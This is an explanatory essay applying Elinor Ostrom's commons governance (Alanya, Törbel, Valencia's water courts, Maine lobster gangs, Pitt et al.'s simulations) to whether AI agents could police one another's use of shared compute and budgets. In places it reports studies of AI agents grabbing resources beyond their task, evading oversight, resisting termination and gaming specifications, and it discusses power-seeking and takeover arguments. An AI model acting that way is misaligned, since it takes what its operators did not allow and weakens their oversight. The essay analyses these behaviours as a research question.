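# Could AI agents police one another as villages police a commons?

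## Shared resources and the question about AI agents

Commons governance is the study of how people who share a pasture, forest, fishery or canal keep one another from using it up. Some communities have done so for centuries by watching what each member takes and punishing overuse with escalating penalties. In 2026 several papers applied the idea to LLM agents, which are large language models that act over many steps, often with tools and memory. Such agents may run on the same machines, spend from the same budget and call the same services. Could they keep one another from taking more than their share, as fishers and herders sometimes do?

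### Hardin's pasture

Around 100 fishers worked the inshore waters of Alanya, in Turkey, many of them in boats of two or three. The fishery is a common-pool resource, meaning that it is hard to keep people out and that whatever one user takes is no longer available to the others. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom, who shared the 2009 Nobel Memorial Prize in economics, set out the idea in *An institutional approach to the study of self-organization and self-governance* (1990), a chapter of her book *Governing the Commons*. She distinguished the fishing ground, which many crews can use at once, from the fish, each of which only one crew can land. The ground keeps yielding fish as long as the crews, on average, catch them no faster than the stock replaces them. From here on, "commons" means the resource together with its users and their rules.

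In 1968 the ecologist Garrett Hardin argued in the journal *Science* that resources of this kind end in ruin. He described a pasture open to all, where a herder who adds an animal keeps the whole gain from it but bears only a share of the damage from overgrazing, so every herder keeps adding animals. Dietz and Ostrom (2002) point out in *The Drama Of The Commons* that if you hold back and your neighbours do not, the resource still collapses and you also lose your share of the short-term benefit. In a later encyclopedia entry, Econlib's *The Tragedy of the Commons*, Hardin wrote that one selfish user gains an advantage over the well-behaved, some of whom then stop behaving well. He also referred there to an "unmanaged" commons, a qualification that concedes a good deal to his critics.

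Ostrom restated his argument as a game in *Reflections on the commons* (1990), the opening chapter of her book. Two herders share a meadow that can feed a fixed number of animals. If each grazes half that number, each earns 10. If both graze as many as they like, each earns nothing. If one does so while the other keeps to half, the first earns 11 and the second loses 1. Each herder therefore earns one unit more by overgrazing, whatever the other does (11 rather than 10, or 0 rather than −1), so if both act in their own interest, both earn nothing.

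Hardin thought that a coercive outside power might have to break the trap, and others have recommended the same. In Ostrom's game, an authority that never errs can solve the problem by fining overgrazers 2 units, because overgrazing beside a restrained neighbour then earns 9 and restraint earns 10. If the authority instead fines a rule-breaker with probability *y* and mistakenly fines a rule-keeper with probability *x*, restraint earns 10 − 2*x* and overgrazing earns 11 − 2*y*, so restraint earns more only if *y* − *x* is greater than one half. When the authority judges correctly 70 percent of the time (*y* = 0.7, *x* = 0.3), both herders overgraze and end up with −1.4 each on average after fines, which is worse than having no authority. It has to be right more than 75 percent of the time. Ostrom had governments in mind, but the same arithmetic applies if a crowd of AI agents does the fining.

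### Ostrom's finding

Ostrom objected that Hardin treated the herders' constraints as fixed. Prisoners in the prisoner's dilemma cannot change the rules that the district attorney sets, but herders can often change theirs. In another version of her game, the two herders first negotiate a contract to split the grazing and the cost of enforcement equally, and they pay someone to enforce it. They will sign as long as each one's share of the enforcement cost is below 10. Because they know the meadow, see each other daily and have a reason to report cheating, they also avoid much of the cost that a distant agency would face.

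Alanya was her first real case. In the early 1970s, fishing crews there were fighting, sometimes violently, over the best spots. Members of the local cooperative spent more than a decade working out a remedy. Each September the licensed fishers draw lots for a list of named fishing sites. Every day until January, while the fish migrate from east to west, each crew moves one site to the east. After January the fish turn back and the crews move west instead. This gives each crew an equal chance at the passing fish and a turn at the good sites. A crew that sneaks to a good site on the wrong day is likely to meet the crew whose turn it is. There have been few breaches, and the fishers have dealt with them at the coffeehouse.

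Ostrom acknowledged that some groups escape the trap and others go on destroying what they live from. She also claimed that imposing a remedy from outside can make things worse. When governments in Thailand, Niger, Nepal and India nationalised forests that villages had long regulated, the results were disastrous, and forests that had limited access became open to anybody. Some countries that did this could not hire enough foresters to enforce the new rules, and paid those they did hire so little that many took bribes.

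What distinguishes the groups that succeed? In a later chapter, written for Ingram and Hong's *Property Rights and Land Policies* (2009), Ostrom recalled spending weeks over case studies of lasting and failed systems, looking for the specific rules that the lasting ones had in common. She found none. The regularities appeared only a level higher, in the kind of rules that users had, and she called them design principles, while doubting that the fishers and irrigators themselves had them consciously in mind. The 1990 book lists eight, of which the three in bold bear most directly on AI agents:

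1. Clear boundaries: users know where the resource ends and who may draw on it.
2. Proportionality: what users may take fits local conditions and what they contribute in labour, materials or money.
3. Collective choice: most of the people who live under the rules can take part in changing them.
4. **Monitoring**: the users, or people who answer to them, check the state of the resource and what each user takes.
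5. **Graduated sanctions**: penalties start small and rise with repetition or seriousness.
6. Conflict resolution: users can settle disputes quickly, cheaply and close to home.
7. Recognition: outside governments do not challenge the users' right to make their own rules.
8. **Nested enforcement**: small groups police themselves inside larger bodies that handle what the groups cannot. (Ostrom's own term, "nested enterprises", covers rule-making and upkeep too.)

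Using only three of Ostrom's eight principles leaves out something useful, but even the full set may not be enough for AI agents. *Governance by Design* (2026), a study of institutions for large societies of AI agents, points out that none of the eight deals with how a community comes to hold its values, because Ostrom's villages could take stable shared values for granted. A population of agents can't assume such values. Ostrom noted that where few people share norms against cheating, a group may need to spend heavily on monitoring and penalties to succeed. Agents without such norms would depend on policing much more than Alanya's fishers did.

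### What AI agents would share

Ostrom's 1990 book lists mainframe computers among the common-pool resources, with processor time as what users take from them. *Reformulating the commons*, a paper she presented in 1998, adds government and corporate treasuries and the Internet. *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (2026) treats an allocation of computing capacity as one such resource and interprets the monitoring principle to include auditing the use of computing and energy. In an agent population, many AI agents, with one owner or several, draw on the same resources. Five kinds of shared resource matter most to such a population.

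| Resource | What one agent's take removes | What the others notice |
|---|---|---|
| Computing capacity | Processor time and memory | Their jobs slow down or wait |
| Electricity | Power that a site can deliver at that moment | Machines run slower or stay off |
| Request quotas | Calls that a service allows an account per minute or day | Their calls fail until the quota resets |
| Shared tools | Room in a database, code store or search service | The tool slows down or fills with bad material |
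| Money | Funds in a common budget | The budget runs out |

The resources AI agents share are an imperfect match for a fishery. Ostrom distinguished a crowded bridge, where the crowding passes, from an overfished sea, which may lose its capacity to produce fish. Computing capacity, electricity and quotas are mostly like the bridge, because when a greedy agent stops, the others have their share back within seconds or by the next day. Money is an exception, because once spent it is gone. So the permanent ruin that Hardin feared is a smaller part of the problem here than in a fishery, and what an agent does with its extra share is a larger part.

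The other difference is how easily users can be excluded. A cloud company can close an account at once, but no fishing village could shut out a boat that quickly. The label "common-pool" fits best where agents of several owners already have legitimate access and nobody has set tight limits on each agent. Where one owner controls everything, capping each agent's use may be simpler than asking the agents to watch one another.

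### Overuse and resource grabs

An agent can exhaust a shared quota by retrying a failed request ten thousand times, or by collecting extra accounts to get more capacity than its task needs. The first agent is merely wasteful, and a warning or a lower limit will probably deal with it. The second has made a resource grab, meaning that it has taken more of a shared resource than the rules allow in order to gain capacity or power. Resource grabs are harder for any system of penalties to handle because what the agent gains may help it avoid or absorb the penalty.

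*SysAdmin* (2026), a study by researchers at Propensity Labs, tested how often current models seek power, which it defined as acquiring resources, evading oversight or resisting termination beyond what the task requires. The researchers had leading models work as system administrators in a realistic Linux test environment and scored five behaviours, including resource acquisition. After correcting the scores against human judgments, they estimated rates from 0 to about 5 percent per model. The scoring caught every case when they explicitly prompted for power-seeking, so missed cases are unlikely to explain the low figures. Gaming the task's specification and resisting changes of goal were more pronounced problems. *Instrumental Choices* (2026) also found that models sometimes break instructions because doing so is useful for the task, though rarely, and not necessarily because they are planning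 against human interests.

These are low rates for single models in test settings. They are less reassuring for a large population, because a small fraction can still be many agents and Hardin's point about the one selfish user may apply.

### Why agents might seek resources at all

Instrumental convergence is the claim that agents with very different goals would tend to seek resources and power. For example, more computing capacity could help both an agent trying to cure a disease and an agent trying to win at chess. *Institutional AI* (2026) lists resource acquisition, self-preservation and self-improvement among the goals such agents would share. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), Carlsmith argued that highly capable agents with faulty objectives would plausibly have incentives to seek power over humans.

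In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, the philosopher Thorstad (2026) separates two ideas that Nick Bostrom's standard statement of the claim combines. The first is that resources would help with a wide range of goals, and the second is that a wide range of intelligent agents would therefore be likely to pursue them. Thorstad accepts that money would serve many of his own goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. Predicting catastrophe requires an even stronger claim, that many agents would pursue power to the point of permanently disempowering humanity, and he argues that the leading arguments do not establish it.

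His objection depends on what else an agent cares about. Commons governance offers a separate reason why an agent might not pursue a useful resource: it may lose more than it gains by taking it. This would apply even to an agent that cares about nothing else. Carlsmith's later essay *A framework for thinking about AI power seeking* allows for this. He observes that the classic arguments rely heavily on the assumption that the AIs could take over the world very easily and by many routes. Without that assumption, an agent deciding whether to seek power faces a much more complicated trade-off.

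### The hopeful argument

Put together, these pieces give an argument that AI agents could keep one another in check:

1. A resource grab is visible, because the other users feel the loss or can read it in the records.
2. Many of those who see it penalise the agent, for instance by refusing to deal with it, cutting its access or reporting it.
3. The penalties together cost the agent more than the grab brings in.
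4. The agent can foresee this, so even one that would gain from more resources holds back.
5. Small groups can do most of this themselves, with larger bodies for the cases that are too big for them, so that no world government is needed.

Suppose, for illustration, that a grab gains an agent 10 units, and that each of 20 others can take away 1 unit by refusing to trade with it. The agent loses 10 units overall if all 20 refuse, but gains 2 if only 8 do. In the second case, the fourth step works against the argument, because an agent that calculates well will see that it would gain from the grab. Imposing penalties also takes effort. Ostrom called enforcing rules a dilemma in its own right, because everyone benefits from it whether or not they contribute, and each user would rather leave it to the others.

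The fourth step needs an agent that remembers or looks up what happens to offenders. *Deliberative Curation* (2026), a proposal for knowledge bases that many agents edit, uses rising penalties like those Ostrom described. It acknowledges that when agents have no memory, or their operators do not respond, these penalties only contain the damage, as when a rate limit slows an agent down without teaching it anything.

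Three views of the argument differ on which of these steps hold. The first is that AI agents can police one another, and that all five steps hold given suitable rules and records. The second is that people must build and back the enforcement. On this view, a sure penalty does deter, but step 2 is false because agents left to themselves will not reliably supply the penalties. The third is that peer policing fails for AI agents. On this view, step 3 is false because a fast or strong enough agent can profit from a grab before the penalties take effect, or despite them.

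## How lasting commons watch and punish their members

The hopeful argument about AI agents depends on penalties larger than the gain from the offence. In the third chapter of *Governing the Commons*, Ostrom (1990) compared long-lasting mountain pastures, forests and irrigation canals in Switzerland, Japan, Spain and the Philippines. She found that a fine was rarely more than a small fraction of what a member could gain by breaking the rule. In Spain, stealing water in a dry season could save a farmer's whole crop and the fine might be a few pennies, yet most farmers obeyed the rules.

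So something besides the size of the fine made people follow the rules. Ostrom chose these cases because they had lasted when others had failed. The youngest is more than a century old and the oldest more than a thousand years. We can learn from them how watching and punishing work when they succeed, but we need statistical comparisons and experiments to learn how often they do.

### A Swiss pasture and three Japanese villages

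Törbel, a Swiss village of about 600 people, founded an association in 1483 to regulate its summer pasture, forests and waste land. A rule of 1517 forbids citizens to send more cows up the mountain than they can feed through the winter. The rule is easy to check because herdsmen look after all the cows together, and someone has to count them at the start of the summer anyway, since each family's share of the cheese depends on how many it sent. A local official fines owners who exceed their quota and keeps half of each fine. Ostrom, who relied on the anthropologist Robert Netting's research, calls these fines substantial and mentions neither a scale of rising penalties nor a separate court. The owners have some control over the people who run the pasture, because they meet every year to discuss the rules and elect the officials.

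Hirano, Nagaike and Yamanaka, three villages near Mount Fuji, had a much fuller set of penalties. Margaret McKean pieced them together in *Making the Commons Work* from local histories and interviews. The villagers cut thatch, fodder and timber on common land, parts of which stayed closed until the headman announced an opening day. In Hirano and Nagaike, young men called detectives patrolled the land every day on horseback. Hirano's detectives came from families that could spare a son and a horse for a whole year, and the job carried prestige. In Nagaike every eligible man took a turn. Yamanaka, the poorest of the three, had no patrol, but anyone could report an offender.

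A detective who caught an offender took his cut grass, tools and horse on the spot. The offender usually got the tools and horse back by apologising and handing over a bottle or two of sake, which the detectives drank. If the offence was larger or the apology poor, the head of his household, his temple priest or his *kumi* (a group of households that answered for one another) had to apologise for him and offer a larger fine. After that the village could cut off social contact with him, then trade, irrigation water and the use of the commons, and finally banish him.

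McKean found only one offence against the commons in the three villages that led to ostracism, and it was trivial. A former headman had cut fresh grass on a holiday when nobody was supposed to work. He argued that the rules did not apply to a man of his rank, refused to apologise and turned away the relatives who tried to mediate. He ended up doing all his trading in distant towns. Eventually the village refused him even help with fires and funerals, which ostracised families normally still received. The village could have overlooked the grass, but his claim to be exempt threatened all the rules.

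Ostracism works just as well when the community is in the wrong. In 1952, according to Time's *Japan*, the villagers of Ueno ostracised a family whose daughter had written to a national newspaper about vote-rigging in the village. Nobody would lend her father tools, and he couldn't find work.

### The water courts of eastern Spain

Near Valencia, the river Turia feeds eight main canals, and farmers run seven of them themselves. In 1435, 84 irrigators from two of the canals met in a monastery to write down who had a right to the water, how to share it in bad years and what fines rule-breakers would pay. When water is short, as it usually is, farms take it in a fixed order from the head of the canal to the tail. Each farmer takes as much as he needs, as long as he wastes none. If his gate is shut when the water arrives, he has to wait for the next round. Ditch-riders patrol the canals. The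 farmers elect the ditch-riders' chief, the syndic, every two or three years. He must farm land on the canal himself, and he can impose fines.

Disputes go to the Tribunal de las Aguas, a water court that has met for centuries on Thursday mornings outside a door of Valencia's cathedral. The hearings have no lawyers and draw many onlookers. The syndics question the parties and decide at once under the rules of the canal concerned, but that canal's own syndic takes no part.

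The best figures on cheating come from Castellón, an irrigated district with similar rules, where two books of fines have survived. The historian Thomas Glick counted 441 fines in 1443 and 499 in 1486. Guards brought about two-thirds of the cases and farmers the rest. The syndic received two-thirds of each fine and the accuser one-third. The rules allowed heavy fines, but the actual ones were a few pennies at most and varied with the gravity of the offence, the state of the economy and probably the offender's means. Two-thirds of the people fined in a year appear in the book only once, and about one in 25 had more than five fines.

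Ostrom used these numbers to estimate how often farmers stole water. Castellón had about 1,000 households. If the rota took two weeks, each household had about 25 chances a year to steal water, or 25,000 in all. The roughly 200 recorded thefts amount to 0.8 percent of those chances. Even if the guards missed three thefts out of four, the rate would be only 3.2 percent. The estimate is rough, since it assumes the length of the rota and treats farmers as equally tempted in wet and dry fortnights, but it would have to be wrong by a very large factor for theft to have been common.

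### Maine's lobster harbours

Lobstermen on the coast of Maine do the punishing themselves. The anthropologist James Acheson described them in *The Lobster Gangs of Maine*. According to *Owning the Sea* (Black, 2016), a student's notes on the book, its main observation is that the lobstermen form groups called gangs that claim and defend areas of the sea, and that the same families have fished the same waters for generations. *Revisiting Lobster Gangs* (Benjamin, 2016) adds that members of a gang share information while competing with one another.

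Some of their customs are stricter than the law. Mainland lobstermen may not set traps in island waters, even where the state permits it, according to Brown Political Review's *Surf and Turf*, and a breach of this custom led to a shooting. Watching takes little effort because each line of traps runs up to a buoy that anyone fishing nearby can see. The usual penalty is to cut the line, so the owner loses the trap. Nobody collects a fine or hears the accused first. Replacing 100 traps cost well over $5,000, according to Bangor Daily News' *Calming wild waters* (2010), an opinion article that complained the industry took such losses too lightly. In 2016 three lobstermen sank another man's boat because they thought he was hauling their traps, according to National Fisherman's *Lobstermen's rules*.

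The state treats this kind of enforcement as an offence. A Maine statute makes cutting a trap line a crime and requires the court to order restitution. After charging two men with interfering with another's gear, the state suspended their licences for three years, and the owner stood to receive $7,384, twice the value of his 71 traps. The law has not stopped the practice. Mainebiz's *$350K lobster turf war being waged in Hancock County's waters* reported that fishermen in one dispute had lost more than 2,500 traps since early summer. The marine patrol suspected up to 15 people but had charged none. Newspapers pick out the quarrels that get out of hand and don't report on a newcomer who takes the hint and moves his traps. Even so, the harbours have more trouble with their penalties than the villages and canals had.

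| Commons | Who watches | Ordinary penalty | Heaviest penalty | Who keeps the fine | Who hears disputes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Törbel | An official, using the cow count | Fine | Not recorded | Official keeps half | No separate court recorded |
| Villages near Mount Fuji | Detectives, or any villager in Yamanaka | Loss of the harvest, and sake | Ostracism, then banishment | Detectives | Village leaders |
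| Valencia and Castellón | Farmers, ditch-riders, syndic | Small fine | Larger fine and damages | In Castellón, syndic two-thirds, accuser one-third | Valencia's Thursday water court |
| Maine harbours | Other lobstermen | Cut trap lines | Sunk boats, violence | Nobody | Nobody in the harbour; state courts afterwards |

Only Maine relies mainly on peer punishment, in which one user accepts a loss to reduce another's gains. The others use formal enforcement, meaning penalties applied by a set procedure or by the system itself, but their users run the procedure. This difference matters for the argument about AI agents, in which many onlookers each take something away from the offender. In Valencia, onlookers watched and complained, and an elected official imposed the fines.

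### Why watching costs so little

When farmers take turns drawing water from a canal, the one whose turn is ending would like to keep his gate open a little longer. The next farmer is waiting beside the canal, because he will lose his turn if he isn't ready when the water comes. He sees any overrun and is hurt most by it. His presence also discourages the first farmer from running over, while the first farmer's presence stops the second from opening his gate early. Ostrom called this kind of monitoring a by-product of the farmers' wish to use their turns fully, and Alanya's fishing rota works the same way.

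Farther south, in Murcia and Orihuela, each farmer has a fixed period to irrigate instead of an open-ended turn, so a neighbour with a clock can tell when the farmer has gone over.

The Japanese villages also chose rules that were easy to check. On open land, villagers could cut only certain trees, below a certain thickness and with certain tools, so a check meant inspecting their wood and tools. On closed land, anyone present was breaking the rules. Yamanaka had no closed reserve until 1939. That year, after the government had taken over a larger slope that the villagers also used, the village closed part of its own commons, partly to make offenders easier to spot. When households in Hirano and Nagaike began racing to cut the most on opening day, the villages pooled the harvest and shared it out equally by lot, so cutting faster no longer got a household a larger share.

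Members of a commons can see each other's work as easily as they see each other's use of the resource. In the northern Philippines, nine irrigation societies maintain a dam of bamboo, banana leaves, sand and rock that the river destroys at least once a year and sometimes three or four times. They divide the rebuilding into sections according to the size of each work team, and the teams can see how far the others have got. In 1980 members owed an average of about 39 days of work and missed only about two, even though the work was unpaid and done in a flooding river.

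Enforcement still takes effort. Castellón's guards handed out more than one fine a day, and Hirano gave up a young man's labour for a year at a time. An easily watched system also isn't always the most productive. The political scientist Arthur Maass and Raymond Anderson compared several Spanish districts and found Valencia the least efficient in its use of other farm inputs and Alicante the most efficient. Alicante's farmers buy water in slips of time, and employees open and close every gate. A farmer there has little opportunity to overrun, just as a cloud customer can't exceed a cap that the provider enforces.

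Villagers standing on a canal bank could see who was taking the water. An AI agent waiting for a shared machine can tell that the machine is busy, but it can tell which agent is using it only if the operator publishes the usage records.

### Who takes the trouble to punish

Noticing an offence may take no effort, but acting on it can mean a quarrel with a neighbour or a morning in court. Obeying the rules while leaving others to punish offenders is known as second-order free-riding, and it is why Ostrom called enforcement a dilemma in its own right. In her chapter for Ingram and Hong, she added that writing the rules is a dilemma of the same kind. A theory that expects people to fail at limiting their own use cannot explain groups that also write and enforce rules.

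Her explanation is that theorists had misjudged the effort and rewards involved. Watching takes little effort for the reasons above, and the person who reports an offence often gets something for it. A Castellón farmer who successfully accused a thief received a third of the fine, and farmers brought a third of the cases. Törbel's official lived partly on what he collected. A good detective in Hirano gained standing in the village, and a lazy guard could lose his post.

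Ostrom pointed out that watching your neighbours also tells you whether they keep the rules, a reward that earlier work had overlooked. You need to know this if you are willing to keep the rules as long as most of them do. Even when you catch nobody, you learn that nobody is taking advantage of you, which is worth knowing before you pass up the chance to steal water yourself. On the older view, a patrol that found no offender used up its members' time and brought them nothing.

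This explains the watching better than the punishing, because a farmer who has found out what his neighbours are doing has no further reason to confront one who cheats. Guards take over that awkward duty. Valencia's farmers pay for them through fees, and those who take the most water pay the most. Second-order free-riding is still possible, but it is easier to check whether a man has paid his share of the guards' wages than whether he has spoken up against his cousin.

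Guards who are paid out of fines benefit when people break the rules. In the weeks before opening day, impatient households near Mount Fuji slipped into the closed reserves so often that the detectives collected more sake in fines than they could drink and gave some away. Guards can also let offenders off. McKean heard that some households deliberately sent daughters to cut grass illegally, and that detectives might overlook this in return for sex. But detectives patrolled in teams and were covered by the system of collective responsibility, so each had reason to report a corrupt colleague before someone caught them both. The duty also rotated, so a man who patrolled one year would be watched by someone else the next. On Valencia's canals, the farmers watched the ditch-riders as well as one another. The syndic, whom the farmers elected, also watched the ditch-riders.

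### Why the first penalty is small

Even a plain rule leaves room for honest mistakes. Ostrom described a village that requires each irrigator to send one person for one day to clean the canals. Does a child of nine count as a person? Are four hours a day? What about a man who cleans only the stretch beside his own field, or one who forgets? Someone heavily fined for such a mistake will think the rules unfair and may be less willing to follow them next time.

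Hardship is another reason. A farmer who usually waits his turn may steal water once, in a drought, to save his crop. The person judging him knows the family, and knows that he himself might be desperate next year. During the depression of the 1930s, almost everyone in Yamanaka broke the forest rules by going out at night to cut trees above the permitted size. Witnesses kept quiet out of sympathy, and the thieves took only what they needed. They were confident that the trouble would pass, and the forest survived. McKean suspected that the rules had been cautious enough to leave room for some theft.

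The deepest reason is that the group needs the offender to go on agreeing to the rules. The political scientist Margaret Levi used the term quasi-voluntary compliance for the way most people pay their taxes. Nobody forces them, but they expect the state to force those who refuse, because nobody wants to be the only one paying. Levi was writing about governments, but Ostrom argued that the members of a commons can give one another the same assurance. Each in effect promises to follow the rules, except in a dire emergency, as long as most of the others do. Besides being fined, an offender who is caught has to stop, often has to give back what he took, and suffers a loss of reputation because everyone hears about it. He also learns that the guards would catch his neighbours just as easily, which makes his own restraint look less foolish.

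Earlier models of such promises were much harsher. A single breach led everyone to abandon the agreement for good, and nobody had to keep watch because all the players already knew what the others had done. Ostrom had never come across a real group that behaved like this. The groups she knew tolerated some cheating, and how much depended on the circumstances. When the same person kept cheating, they became alarmed and raised the penalty, partly to stop him and partly to discourage others from joining in.

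This kind of consent also depends on members expecting to benefit from the resource later. In an essay on common property, McKean wrote that when a government hands a community's forest to someone else, villagers who used to guard the forest start to poach in it. They still live beside it and can get in, but they no longer have a reason to spare it or watch over it.

### Where disputes go

Most disputes near Mount Fuji ended when the culprit, or his household, *kumi* or priest, apologised. Village leaders handled harder cases. One former detective in Hirano recalled finding thirty people, including the heads of leading households, cutting poles for their vegetable trellises in a closed reserve. They feared their crops would fail because the headman had set the opening day too late. The detectives were outnumbered and outranked, so they took the matter to the village's top leaders. The offenders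 had a genuine complaint about the date, but they still had to donate to the village school, a light penalty for a mass breach. When an intruder came from another village, that village's leaders had to come and apologise.

Valencia's ditch-riders answer to their canal's syndic, and anyone who objects to a decision by either can take it to the Thursday court. The syndic sits on that court, but its other members come from other canals. After the hearings, the syndics may meet again as a committee for all seven canals to decide when to introduce the low-water rules, which no single canal could decide alone. Murcia has 30 canal communities, too many for all their syndics to sit on one court, so every month it draws a new court of five syndics and two inspectors by lot.

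These layers are an example of nested enforcement. Ostrom reasoned that the users of a small side canal have different problems from everyone who depends on the main river works, and that rules at one level won't last without rules at the others. Swiss pastures offer some support. Overuse there is rare, but some of it happened where several villages shared a mountain without common rules above the village level. The Philippine societies fit the pattern too. Each manages its own money and disputes, while the federation of all nine decides when to rebuild the dam. In very dry periods, the upstream societies let the full flow pass to those downstream for several consecutive nights.

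Maine has upper levels of governance, but they do not fit the harbours well. The 2,500-trap dispute ran along the boundary between two of the state's lobster zones. Between 1995 and 1998, the legislature and the councils that run these zones limited the number of traps per licence. Fishery managers had hoped for less fishing, but Acheson found that the total number of traps in Maine waters rose greatly. Punishing the harbours' way of enforcing their boundaries also breaks Ostrom's seventh principle, that outside governments should leave users free to make their own rules. But the state has a good case for doing so, since the harbours' penalties include destroying other people's property on suspicion.

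### What a breach earns

The first penalties do little by themselves to deter members, as a simple calculation shows. If we take each breach separately and ignore the future, a member gains from breaking a rule when the benefit is greater than the chance of getting caught multiplied by the penalty. Suppose, for illustration, that a breach brings 10 units and that guards catch four offenders out of five. The penalty is 2 units for the first breach, 8 for the second, and expulsion, a loss of 100 units, for the third. The expected penalties are then 1.6, 6.4 and 80 units, so only the third is large enough to deter a breach.

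| Offence | Penalty if caught | Average penalty (0.8 × penalty) | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2 | 1.6 | +8.4 |
| Second | 8 | 6.4 | +3.6 |
| Third | 100 | 80 | −70 |

The first two offences are profitable and the third is ruinous. Someone who cared only about gains and fines would break the rule until the guards had caught him twice, then stop. With a detection chance of 0.8, he would commit 2.5 breaches on average (1.25 for each time he is caught), earning 25 units and losing 10 in fines. If all 100 members of a group reasoned this way, the commons would have to withstand about 250 breaches before they stopped. Graduated sanctions therefore stop habitual offenders, but only if the group can survive a first offence, and usually a second.

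Real villages did better than this, partly because they took back the proceeds. If caught offenders lose what they took, as they did near Mount Fuji, only the one in five who escapes keeps the gain. The first offence then earns 0.4 on average (0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 2) and the second loses 4.4. Any fine above 2.5 makes a breach unprofitable, whereas a group that lets offenders keep their gains needs a fine above 12.5. Castellón couldn't recover stolen water once it had soaked into a field, so a farmer's fear of losing his good name must have done more to deter theft there. If he valued his good name at more than 10.5 units, a fine of 2 was enough.

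Expulsion, the last penalty, deters members only to the extent that they lose something by leaving. A banished Japanese villager lost his irrigation water, his fodder and his neighbours, and villagers expected their grandchildren to farm the same land. If an expelled member lost only 12 units instead of 100, even the third offence would leave him 0.4 units better off. An AI agent might lose roughly that little if its operator can open a new account the next morning.

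The scheme does not cover a first offence too large to survive, such as one agent grabbing enough resources to control the machines. Villagers sometimes faced similar dangers. During a severe drought in Shiwa, another Japanese village, a single farmer who broke a dike to get water could have done enormous harm to the others, and the guards were as tempted as everyone else. All the adult men patrolled the dikes together every night until the emergency was over, watching one another, rather than relying on fining the first man to break one.

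## The view that AI agents can police one another

People who think AI agents can police one another start from the differences between agents and village guards. The men of Shiwa could patrol their dikes every night of a drought, but they could not have kept it up all year, whereas an agent doesn't sleep. An agent can also read a complete log of who used which machine, when and how much, while a village guard saw only the stretch of canal he was walking along. Castellón's farmers had about 25,000 chances a year to steal water, far too many for the guards to watch. A simple program could compare 25,000 log entries with the rota in seconds, and report what it found without the risk of offending a neighbour.

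The more often violations are detected, the smaller the penalty needed to deter them. If guards catch one thief in four and the thief keeps what he took, a fine has to exceed 40 units to outweigh a gain of 10. If the records expose 99 thieves in 100, a fine of just over 10 is enough. Punishing may also take less effort. Harré (2025), in *From Firms to Computation*, points out that agents who already deal with one another can watch and penalise their partners without a separate monitoring system or a central enforcer.

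AI agents can police one another only if complete logs are open to other agents and those agents act on what they read. Experiments with language models have begun to test whether agents do act on what they read.

### Ostrom's principles as program rules

Computer scientists took up Ostrom's work well before LLM agents existed. In *Axiomatisation of Socio-Economic Principles for Self-Organising Institutions* (2012), Pitt, Schaumeier and Artikis considered vehicle networks, cloud services and power grids, where devices with different owners share energy or computing capacity. These systems need decisions too quickly and too often for a human operator to make them, and a central controller would defeat the purpose of an open network. The three researchers therefore looked for rules that would keep the system running for a long time, even if it did not always allocate resources optimally.

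They wrote six of Ostrom's eight principles in the Event Calculus, a logic for working out what is true after a series of events. The agents fill four roles. Members may draw on the resource, a gatekeeper admits and expels them, a monitor reports what they take, and a head allocates shares and imposes penalties. The logic separates what an agent can physically do from what the rules entitle it to do. Any agent can take from the pool, but only a member in good standing can make a valid request.

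Suppose a member with a ration of 40 units takes 50. The monitor reports this, which raises the member's offence count from zero to one and gives the head the power to suspend its right to make requests. The head can later restore the right, but the count stays at one. A second breach raises the count to two, and the group may then expel the member if it has set its limit at two. A member can appeal, and a successful appeal lowers its count by one. Members also vote on whether to share the resource by queue or by equal ration, and a higher-level rule lets them change how they count the votes.

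Pitt and colleagues covered Ostrom's seventh principle, freedom from outside interference, only by including no outside government in the simulation. They left nested enforcement for later work.

### What the simulations found

Each trial had 100 members and 20 outsiders drawing on a pool of up to 10,000 units for up to 500 steps. In nine steps out of ten, each member wanted about 50 units. The pool's refill rate changed every 50 steps, so lean periods followed plentiful ones. Half the outsiders stole. In the harder runs, half the members would also take up to 20 percent more than their share, and 5 percent took the wrong amount by mistake. Under graduated sanctions, a member went without for five steps the first time it was caught, ten the second time and 15 the third, and after that the group expelled it.

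Pitt and colleagues added the principles step by step and ran each combination 100 times. They measured the total the agents took from a pool during its lifetime, excluding resources used for monitoring. The agents could have taken at most about 2.002 million units.

| Members | Principles in force | Total taken (thousands) | What happened to the pools |
|---|---|---|---|
| All honest | Boundaries | 597 | All empty after about 140 steps |
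| All honest | Boundaries, allocation rules | 780 | A fifth lasted more than twice as long |
| All honest | Boundaries, allocation rules, voting | 1,993 | All lasted |
| Half overtaking, some mistakes | Boundaries, allocation rules, voting | 765 | Four-fifths empty before step 140, the rest soon after 300 |
| Half overtaking, some mistakes | The same, plus monitoring | 1,000 | Very few emptied |
| Half overtaking, some mistakes | The same, plus graduated sanctions | 1,537 | None emptied |
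| Half overtaking, some mistakes | The same, plus appeals | 1,581 | Very few emptied |

The results for graduated sanctions matter most for AI agents. With monitoring alone, the group expelled a member at its first reported offence. This saved most of the pools, but the group lost far more than the 50 members who were taking too much, because the others made mistakes. Graduated sanctions kept many more members in the group. An agent that retries a failed request too often is like the villager who misunderstands his canal duty, and a group that expelled every such agent would soon have few members left.

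The gain from voting is harder to interpret because voting also made reviews more frequent. Members voted on the allocation method at every step. Without voting, an outside party chose the method by the same criteria but reviewed its choice only every 50 steps. Quicker adjustment probably explains most of the difference, and an outside controller that reviewed its choice at every step might have done as well.

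Monitoring could also drain the pool, because each check on a member used up 50 units. When all the members were honest, ten checks a step emptied every pool before step 150, while one check a step emptied very few. When half the members were taking too much, 30 percent of the pools ran dry under heavy monitoring, compared with all of those under light monitoring or none. A group therefore needed to know how honest its members were before deciding how closely to watch them. This problem would largely disappear if a check used 5 units instead of 50, because ten checks would then use no more than one did in the simulation, and a group of honest members could watch closely with little risk of emptying its pool.

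But the simulation assumed much of what needs to be shown before concluding that AI agents can police one another. The monitor always knows exactly what a member took and reports it truthfully. No member takes more than a fifth above its share, so none tries to take enough at once to cripple the group. Members can become more compliant after a penalty because the programmers gave them that response. The results therefore show what penalties achieve if offenders react to them. Pitt and colleagues concluded that the principles are necessary and sufficient for lasting institutions of this kind, but in their runs with honest members, three principles were enough and adding heavy monitoring did harm.

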